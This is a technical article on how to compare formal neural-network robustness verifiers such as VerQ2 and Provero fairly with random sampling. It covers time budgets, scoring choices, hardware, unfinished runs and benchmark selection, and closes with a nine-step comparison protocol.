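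| Step between inputs | Inputs (N) | Misclassified inputs (K) | Robust share (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 9 | 4 | 0.556 |
| 1/8 | 25 | 9 | 0.640 |
| 1/16 | 81 | 30 | 0.630 |
| 1/32 | 289 | 99 | 0.657 |
| None (share of the area) | infinite | 34.7% of the area | 0.653 |

As the grid gets finer, R approaches the share of the area without errors, but not steadily. A proof over the real numbers that R = 1 would hold on every grid if the program's arithmetic were exact. Finding R = 1 on a grid does not prove the result for the real numbers, because there can be errors between the grid points.

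On a real device, changing the format usually changes the rounding inside the network as well as the grid, and this can reverse a yes-or-no verdict. Giacobbe and colleagues built a one-input network that is robust between 0.5 and 2.5 with one or three fractional bits, but not with two.

Floating-point formats pose another problem because their numbers are unevenly spaced. Just over half of all 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1 are smaller than about 10⁻¹⁹. If a tester weighted every number in that range equally, R would mostly describe inputs with features that are practically zero. Images usually have a natural grid of 256 evenly spaced levels per pixel, but many physical measurements have no natural grid. A value of R for such measurements means little unless the tester also states the grid or distribution used to compute it.

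## Comparing the methods under equal time

Enumeration, sampling and formal methods all give better answers with more time, so a claim that one outperforms another means little unless both ran for the same time. Downing and colleagues ran a random sampler on each region for as long as VerQ2 had taken, and concluded that VerQ2 performs better. That conclusion is well supported for regions with few or no errors. In other regions, which method performs better depends on how common the errors are, how fast the sampler runs and how performance is measured.

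### VerQ2 and sampling on 160 regions

The tests used Parkinson's networks in 16 sizes, with 15 to 70 hidden nodes in one, two or three layers. Each network had ten regions, and VerQ2 had 30 minutes per region.

| VerQ2's result | Regions | VerQ2, average time | Enumeration, estimated time | Share of the region a sampler covers in VerQ2's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, R = 1 | 114 | 55.5 s | 80,821 s | 0.07% |
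| Exact, R below 1 | 5 | 73.5 s | 90,262 s | 0.08% |
| Upper bound only | 41 | 1,088 s | 91,523 s | 1.2% |

The last column is VerQ2's time divided by the estimated enumeration time, which assumes that the sampler runs inputs at the same speed as the enumerator.

Where VerQ2 finished, it was an estimated 1,200 to 1,500 times as fast as enumeration. Where it did not finish, it was an estimated 84 times as fast but gave only an upper bound on R, whereas enumeration would have given the exact value. VerQ2 averaged 321 seconds over all 160 regions, almost six times its average on the regions it proved robust.

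Downing and colleagues then ran the sampler and compared how many misclassified inputs each method had found. They show the results in two charts, but the text and the chart labels differ on which regions were included. The text describes the test as a closer look at the 41 unfinished regions, while the labels refer to all tests and to all tests with R below 1. If the labels are right, the first chart covers 160 regions. The second covers 46, assuming that VerQ2 found at least one error in every unfinished region.

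The choice of regions affects the comparison because a sampler that covers 0.1% of a region cannot give an exact answer. If an exact answer counts as a win, VerQ2 is sure to win in 119 of the 160 regions (74%), but in only five of the 46 regions with errors.

Downing and colleagues report that VerQ2 does better even without the fully robust regions. If they mean that it won more than half of the remaining 46, it needed at least 24 wins. It could have reached 24 by winning 19 of the 41 unfinished regions and all five of the others. Sampling could therefore have done better in 22 of the 41 regions where the outcome was open.

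### The 2023 pilot

Downing had tried this design on an earlier version of the tool, using networks with 20 to 70 internal nodes and a limit of 10 minutes. A second program then ran distinct inputs from the same region for as long as the formal tool had taken. The formal tool did better in over half the cases, either by giving an exact result or by finding more errors.

Running every input in one of these regions would have taken 5.42 hours. Even with the full 10 minutes, the second program could cover only about 3% of a region, so it could not match an exact result. The figure of "over half" therefore combines cases whose outcome the experiment's design had already decided with cases where either method could have found more errors.

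To get reference values of R for a later tool based on interval bounds, Downing planned to sample each region for at least two hours and check statistically that the estimate was probably within 5% of the true R. That precision needs only a few hundred draws. An estimate that rough would also be useless for regions like region 2 of the Parkinson's tests, where R differs from 1 by about one part in eight million, because a reference value has to be more precise than the differences between the methods being compared.

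### VerQ2 and Provero

Downing and colleagues also compared VerQ2 with Provero, the sampling tool that tests whether the misclassified share is below a threshold. They wrote their own version because the original does not accept fixed-point inputs or regions with ordering conditions. Provero needs a threshold from the user, so they added a search that starts at 0.5 and keeps halving the range of possible values. The tolerance η was 0.001 and the error probability δ was 0.01. Each search had a 30-minute limit but could stop once the range was no wider than η.

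In the 119 regions that VerQ2 counted exactly, Provero used the full 30 minutes and left a range 0.00195 wide on average. VerQ2 took about a minute and gave a range of zero width.

The figure 0.00195 is 1/512 to five decimals, the width of a range from 0 to 1 after nine halvings. A tenth halving would have reduced the width to 0.00098, narrow enough for the search to stop. Since the average is the same for the robust regions and for those with a few errors, the halving search probably determined it, rather than the errors.

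The search probably did not stop there for lack of draws. In tests by Provero's developers with the same tolerance and a threshold of 0.0001, the tool used about 80,000 draws on average, which take two seconds at 25 microseconds each. The search may have repeated a step that could not narrow the range. When Provero returns yes at a threshold of 1/1,024, its guarantee still allows a share of up to 0.00098 + 0.001 = 0.00198, slightly more than 1/512.

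A plain random sampler can make 2.2 million draws in 55.5 seconds, VerQ2's average time on the robust regions. If none of them is an error, the misclassified share is below about two in a million with 99% confidence. That range is over 900 times narrower than Provero's and takes a thirtieth of Provero's time. VerQ2 is still better on these regions because its answer is exact and certain, but the comparison with Provero greatly exaggerates how much more precise it is than sampling.

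In the 41 unfinished regions, Provero took 1,715 seconds on average, and its upper bound on R averaged 0.056 lower than VerQ2's. Downing and colleagues describe VerQ2's bound as not much higher.

But a difference of 0.056 represents many errors. VerQ2's solver took about 10 milliseconds per solution in the Iris tests. At that rate, it could count at most 180,000 errors in 30 minutes, which would lower the upper bound by only 0.00005 in a region of 3.7 billion inputs. VerQ2's upper bounds must therefore have been very close to 1, and Provero's must have averaged about 0.944. If Provero's bounds hold, at least 5.6% of the inputs in these regions are errors on average, or about 200 million per region, and VerQ2 had counted less than a thousandth of them.

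The average does not show how many of the 41 regions have that many errors. The differences add up to 2.3 and none can exceed 1, so at least three regions contributed.

### The share of errors at which sampling finds more

A sampler that draws n inputs finds nK/N errors on average. It therefore finds more than a formal method's count c, on average, when

K/N > c/n.

In region 3, VerQ2 found 10,179 errors. If VerQ2 ran for the full 30 minutes, a sampler taking 25 microseconds per input had time for 72 million draws, so c/n is about 0.00014. The sampler would find more errors than VerQ2 if the region contained more than about 545,000. At that crossover, the sampler's count has a standard deviation of about 100, so a true share of errors 5% above or below the crossover almost certainly determines which method finds more.

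Downing and colleagues do not give the running time for region 3. If it was 1,088 seconds, the average for unfinished regions, the sampler could make only 43.5 million draws in that time, and the crossover would rise to 0.00023.

The same rule is equivalent to n/N > c/K, where n/N is the share of the region that the sampler has covered and c/K is the share of the errors that the formal method has found. In 30 minutes the sampler covers 1.9% of region 3, so VerQ2 finds more errors than the sampler if it finds more than 1.9% of them in the same time.

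A third way to compare the methods is by time per error. If one run of the network takes t seconds and a share p of the region is misclassified, sampling takes t/p seconds per error. If the formal method takes s seconds per error, sampling is faster when p > t/s. If VerQ2 used the full 30 minutes in region 3, it averaged 0.18 seconds per error. With t at 25 microseconds, the crossover is again p = 0.00014. At the Iris rate of 10 milliseconds per error, it would be 0.0025.

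The time budget cancels out of this last form if both methods find errors at a steady rate. Sampling finds them at a steady rate, but VerQ2 has to follow a path through the whole network before it can count anything, so sampling has an advantage when the budget is very short.

In 1,088 seconds, the sampler finds about 2.4 million errors in a region where 5.6% of inputs are errors, and VerQ2 at its Iris rate finds about 109,000. Downing and Bultan expected this pattern, writing that sampling gives usable estimates much faster in less robust regions.

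Speeding up the sampling program lowers the crossover by the same factor. Compiled code could plausibly run inputs 47 times as fast. A 30-minute sample would then cover 88% of region 3, and the crossover would fall to three errors per million inputs, just above the minimum of 2.6 per million that VerQ2 has already proved. The sampler would find more errors than VerQ2 unless VerQ2 had found at least 88% of them.

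### How the winner depends on the score

The number of errors found is only one possible score. The next table compares VerQ2 with a sampler that takes 25 microseconds per input, using VerQ2's average time for each kind of region and 30 minutes for region 3. It assumes that region 3 has no errors beyond the 10,179 that VerQ2 counted. The last row uses the scoring system of the yearly verification competition, which gives 10 points for correctly proving or refuting robustness and zero for a timeout.

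| Score | Region 1, 55.5 s | Region 2, 73.5 s | Region 3, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value of R | VerQ2 | VerQ2 | neither |
| Errors found | tie at 0 | VerQ2 (374 against 0.4 on average) | VerQ2 (10,179 against about 190) |
| Certain upper bound on R | tie at 1 | VerQ2 | VerQ2 |
| Width of the certain range | VerQ2 (0 against 0.999) | VerQ2 (0 against 0.999) | sampling (0.981 against nearly 1) |
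| Width of the 95% confidence range | VerQ2 (0 against 0.000001) | VerQ2 (0 against 0.000001) | sampling (0.0000007 against nearly 1) |
| Competition points | VerQ2 (10 against 0) | VerQ2 (10 against 3 on average) | tie at 10 |

VerQ2 and the sampler tie at zero errors in region 1, but VerQ2 has proved that there are none, while the sampler has only failed to find any. Comparing them only by error count would record 114 such ties in the 160 regions and ignore VerQ2's proofs, which are its greatest strength.

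In region 3, the sampler's certain range and confidence range are both narrower than VerQ2's range, because VerQ2 reported no lower bound on R. The sampler's certain range is still too wide to be of much use, but its confidence range is very narrow.

The crossover also depends on the score. The sampler's certain upper bound would be tighter than VerQ2's only if region 3 contained more than 545,000 errors, but its 95% confidence bound would usually be tighter with about 11,500, which is 13% more than VerQ2 counted. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of error would therefore prefer the sampler's upper bound in many regions where VerQ2 finds far more errors than the sampler does.

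When the methods are scored by the distance between the reported value and the true R, sampling clearly does better in regions with many errors. Where 5.6% of the inputs are misclassified, an estimate from a sample of 43.5 million is typically off by about 0.00003, while VerQ2's upper bound, read as an estimate, is off by almost 0.056.

A tester who only wants to know whether a region contains any errors could instead compare how long each method takes to find the first one. In region 3 the sampler finds one after 9.5 seconds on average, and in region 2 after a little over three minutes. Downing and colleagues report total times, which are not enough for this comparison because VerQ2 may have found its first error long before it stopped.

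### Hardware, batching and set-up

Giving each method the same amount of time gives them equal resources only if they run on comparable machines and use them about equally efficiently. The sampler in the VerQ2 study was probably less efficient, because most of its 25 microseconds per input went to overhead.

In the 41 unfinished regions, a program 84 times as fast could have run every input in the time that VerQ2 used. Two processor cores running the compiled program would be enough, and they would give the exact R instead of an upper bound. In the regions that VerQ2 finished, the program would have to be about 1,200 to 1,500 times as fast. If a graphics processor reached the speed assumed earlier, it would enumerate region 1 in less than VerQ2's average of 55.5 seconds, so even VerQ2's advantage in giving exact results could depend on the quality of the competing program.

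A fair comparison would also run VerQ2 on several cores, since the branches of its search are independent and could be explored in parallel.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, considers how to compare verifiers that run on CPUs with those that run on GPUs. A CPU method can work on a separate question on each core, while a GPU method uses the whole GPU for one question, and GPUs usually cost more to run. König concludes that an unbiased comparison is difficult, and reports results for the two groups both together and separately. A tester could also compare the number of regions solved per hour on the whole machine, or per unit of cost.

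A speedup from batching can easily be mistaken for a better algorithm. The few-pixel verifier FocusBranch has the advantage of batching over the improved CoVerD. When Deng and colleagues tested both on convolutional networks with five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 274 images and the improved CoVerD verified 196. FocusBranch can rarely use its new way of starting the search on these networks, so much of its lead probably comes from batching. The new starting method plays a larger part on fully connected networks, where FocusBranch verified 367 images and the improved CoVerD verified 179.

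The measured time should also include set-up. VerQ2 has to count the inputs in the region, a sampler may have to build a shuffled list, and a GPU program has to load the network. A few seconds of preparation would matter in a 55-second run but hardly affect a 30-minute one.

Tuning is a less visible kind of set-up. König notes that developers in the verification competition see the benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their tools and settings to them. König ran every tool with its default settings, as someone without specialist knowledge would. Either choice is reasonable if it applies to every method. If developers tune their formal tool but write a sampler only as a baseline, the comparison favours the formal tool.

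### Choosing the time limit

When the sampler's time limit is VerQ2's running time, the two methods are always compared at the moment VerQ2 stops. In a region that VerQ2 counts exactly, this is the most favorable moment for VerQ2, because it has no exact answer until then, while the sampler's result improves gradually. Comparing both methods at times chosen in advance, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, would also show how they perform before VerQ2 finishes.

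The equal-time rule has another drawback in the unfinished regions, where VerQ2 often stopped early because its solver returned "unknown", and the sampler then had to stop too. The sampler had 1,088 seconds on average, about 60% of the 30 minutes that a user would have been willing to wait. A user whose formal tool stops after ten minutes can spend the other twenty on sampling.

Downing and colleagues used a different rule for Provero, letting it run for up to 30 minutes even when VerQ2 had finished in one. That rule favours Provero, so VerQ2's better result is stronger evidence in its favour. The two comparisons measure different things, so their results can't be combined into a ranking of VerQ2, Provero and plain sampling.

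The length of a time limit can also favour one method, even when the limit is the same for every tool. Deng and colleagues gave every tool 30 minutes on most networks, while CoVerD's developers had allowed five hours per image. A tool that makes slow, steady progress does better under the longer limit. Testing at several limits would show whether the ranking changes.

### Robust regions and unfinished runs

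Fully robust regions made up 71% of the VerQ2 tests. Downing and colleagues acknowledge that VerQ2 obviously outperforms sampling on these regions, so its overall win rate depends heavily on how many of them the tester includes. If VerQ2 won every robust region and half of the others, it would win 86% of 160 tests when 114 of the regions were robust, but 56% when 20 were.

Perturbation size affects the mix of robust and non-robust regions because smaller regions are more often robust. Downing and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting robust regions separately in their tables and second chart.

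Unfinished runs need similar care because leaving them out can make a weak method look fast. Deng and colleagues average each tool's time over only the images that the tool verified. On one small network for handwritten digits, this produces the following figures:

| Pixels changed | Images to verify | Improved CoVerD, verified | Improved CoVerD, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 | 78 | 109 s |
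| 5 | 73 | 37 | 90.5 s |
| 6 | 61 | 19 | 33.1 s |

The average time falls as the task gets harder because it covers only verified images, and only the easiest images are still verified. At six pixels, FocusBranch verified 49 of the 61 images in an average of 53.5 seconds, so it appears slower than the improved CoVerD. If every unverified image counts as 1,800 seconds, the averages become 397 seconds for FocusBranch and 1,250 for the improved CoVerD. Deng and colleagues also report the number of images verified, so readers can see the problem, but a reader who compared only the average times would choose the wrong tool.

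Counting each timeout as a run that took the full time limit creates another problem, because the result then depends on the limit. Plotting the number of regions solved against time avoids both problems.

The speed-ups that Downing and colleagues report for VerQ2's two shortcuts also exclude some timeouts, so they do not show whether the shortcuts help on the hardest problems.

### Estimated times and copied results

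Downing and colleagues state clearly that the enumeration times in the VerQ2 study are estimates. An estimate is acceptable for a program that does the same work on every input, but it includes any inefficiency in the program that the tester timed.

A table should mark estimated times and give the measured time per input, so that readers can work out how a faster program would change the comparison. A longer timed run, for example over ten million inputs, would help to separate start-up time from the time per input.

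Results taken from other studies should also be marked as such. Deng and colleagues could not run the improved CoVerD on one colour-image network with their machine, so they used the results from the paper that introduced the method. They counted runs longer than 1,800 seconds as timeouts and left out the average time because the machines differed. The number of images verified within the limit still depends on the machine, though less directly than the average time.

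### Comparing guarantees of the same kind

If the score requires proof, sampling loses no matter how much time it has, unless it runs every input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example from the search for circuits, which are small parts of a neural network that behave like the whole. Its algorithm removes components one at a time and keeps each removal if the remaining circuit still gives nearly the same outputs. One version checks the outputs on sampled inputs, and another uses a verifier to prove that they stay close throughout a continuous region around those inputs.

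| Dataset | Time, sampling | Time, verification | Robust circuits, sampling | Robust circuits, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% | 100% |

The verified version reaches 100% by design, because it accepts a removal only if the circuit passes the same kind of test that the score uses. It also had about 2,000 to 18,000 times as much time as sampling. The experiment shows that a quick check on sampled inputs often accepts circuits that fail somewhere in the region, but not how well sampling would do with ten minutes per circuit.

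With equal time, the sampler could test each removal on thousands of times as many inputs and reject many more bad removals. The tester could also score both versions on the share of the region where the circuit stays close to the network. A circuit that fails on one input in a billion and a circuit that fails on half of all inputs both count as failures in the table, though for many purposes they are very different.

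The VerQ2 comparisons also mix different kinds of guarantees. VerQ2's count is certain under its model of the network, while Provero's bounds have a 1% error probability for each test. Downing and colleagues rightly give VerQ2 credit for this. To show the difference, a study can report certain bounds and confidence bounds in separate columns and fill in as many as possible for each method. A sampler can provide both, and so can VerQ2, since a certain bound also holds with 95% confidence.

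### Benchmarks and baselines

Fair rules for a comparison don't help much if the chosen networks suit one method. König criticises studies of neural network verifiers for testing on a small number of benchmarks, often ones that developers made for their own method. It is also often unclear how the competing methods were chosen, and several tools are claimed to be the best although no one has compared them directly.

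The yearly competition partly solves this problem. In 2022 it compared 12 verifiers on 12 benchmarks, six of which tested local robustness of image classifiers. But the participants proposed the benchmarks, and the rules for running and scoring tools have changed from year to year. König mainly objects that ranking tools by total score suggests that one tool is best everywhere and hides whether the others solve different problems.

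König ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each classifier. The tests took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. Among 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of the five CPU verifiers solved 1,913, but all five solved only 42. At least one of the three GPU verifiers solved 2,308, and all three solved 948. A different selection of questions could therefore easily change which verifier performs best.

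König uses two measures of a verifier's contribution to a group of tools, neither of which can be read from a total score. The marginal contribution is the number of problems the group would no longer solve without that verifier. The Shapley value is the average number of problems the verifier adds, taken over every order in which the tools could join the group, so it gives partial credit for problems that several tools can solve.

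These measures suit a comparison between counting and sampling. Suppose a region counts as solved when a method determines R to within one in a million with at least 95% confidence. VerQ2 solves the 119 regions that it counts exactly. A plain sampler with 30 minutes can solve many of the same regions, since 72 million draws with no misclassification limit the misclassified share to about 0.04 in a million. It can also solve regions like region 3, where VerQ2 has no useful lower bound. VerQ2's marginal contribution would then be small. If only exact answers count, VerQ2 contributes all 119 regions and the sampler contributes none.

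The choice of baseline also affects the comparison. Random sampling is a natural baseline when methods are scored by the width of a bound on R, but a weak one when they are scored by the number of errors found. An attack that searches for errors can find them much faster, and each error it finds lowers the certain upper bound as much as one found by random sampling. A study that claims to find more errors than other methods should include such an attack.

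### A protocol for a fair comparison

An engineer with a small fixed-point network could run the following comparison on one machine, starting from the experimental data that Downing and colleagues have published.

1. **Fix the problem.** Write down the number format, the rounding rule and the rule for breaking ties, and use one program to define the correct label for every method. Choose the regions before running any method, and compute N for each.
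2. **Sort the regions.** Draw 100,000 random inputs from each region, which takes 2.5 seconds at 25 microseconds each. Group the regions into those with no errors in this sample, those with 1 to 100 and those with more. A region at the crossover of 0.00014 would give about 14 errors. Report every later result separately for each group.
3. **Find the true values where possible.** Enumerate every region that compiled or batched code can finish in a few hours, and record K. These long runs serve as a reference and are not part of the contest.
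4. **Prepare each method properly.** Use compiled or batched code for the sampler and several cores for the formal tool. Tune both on regions that you won't use for the results, and spend the same amount of effort on each. If one needs a graphics processor and the other does not, report the cost of the hardware per hour.
5. **Set the times in advance.** Allow 30 minutes per region and record results after 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,800 seconds. Start the clock before loading the network. If a method finishes early, carry its answer forward. If it gives up, record when and why.
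6. **Record the same results for every method.** At each of these times, write down the certain lower and upper bounds on R, the 95% confidence bounds, the number of distinct errors and whether R is exact. Use confidence bounds that allow for repeated looks, because the sampler reports five times.
7. **Check the answers.** Run every error that the formal tool reports through the program from step 1. Where K is known, confirm that all certain bounds contain the true R, and treat any that do not as a bug. About one set of confidence bounds in 20 may fail by chance.
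8. **Account for luck.** One sampling run can be lucky. Where K is known, the hypergeometric formula gives the probability of every possible error count after n draws, so measuring the sampler's speed once is enough. Elsewhere, repeat the sampling with at least ten different random seeds.
9. **Publish wins, ties and losses for each score.** Include every unfinished run, mark all estimated times, and state the time per input for the sampler and the time per error for the formal tool. With those two speeds, readers can calculate the crossover for their own machines.

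With a limit of 30 minutes per region, each method takes at most 80 hours for 160 regions, or about five hours if 16 regions run at once on separate cores. VerQ2 ran for only about 14 hours in total because it finished most regions early. The enumeration in step 3 adds about 80 hours of processor time at 1.9 million inputs a second.
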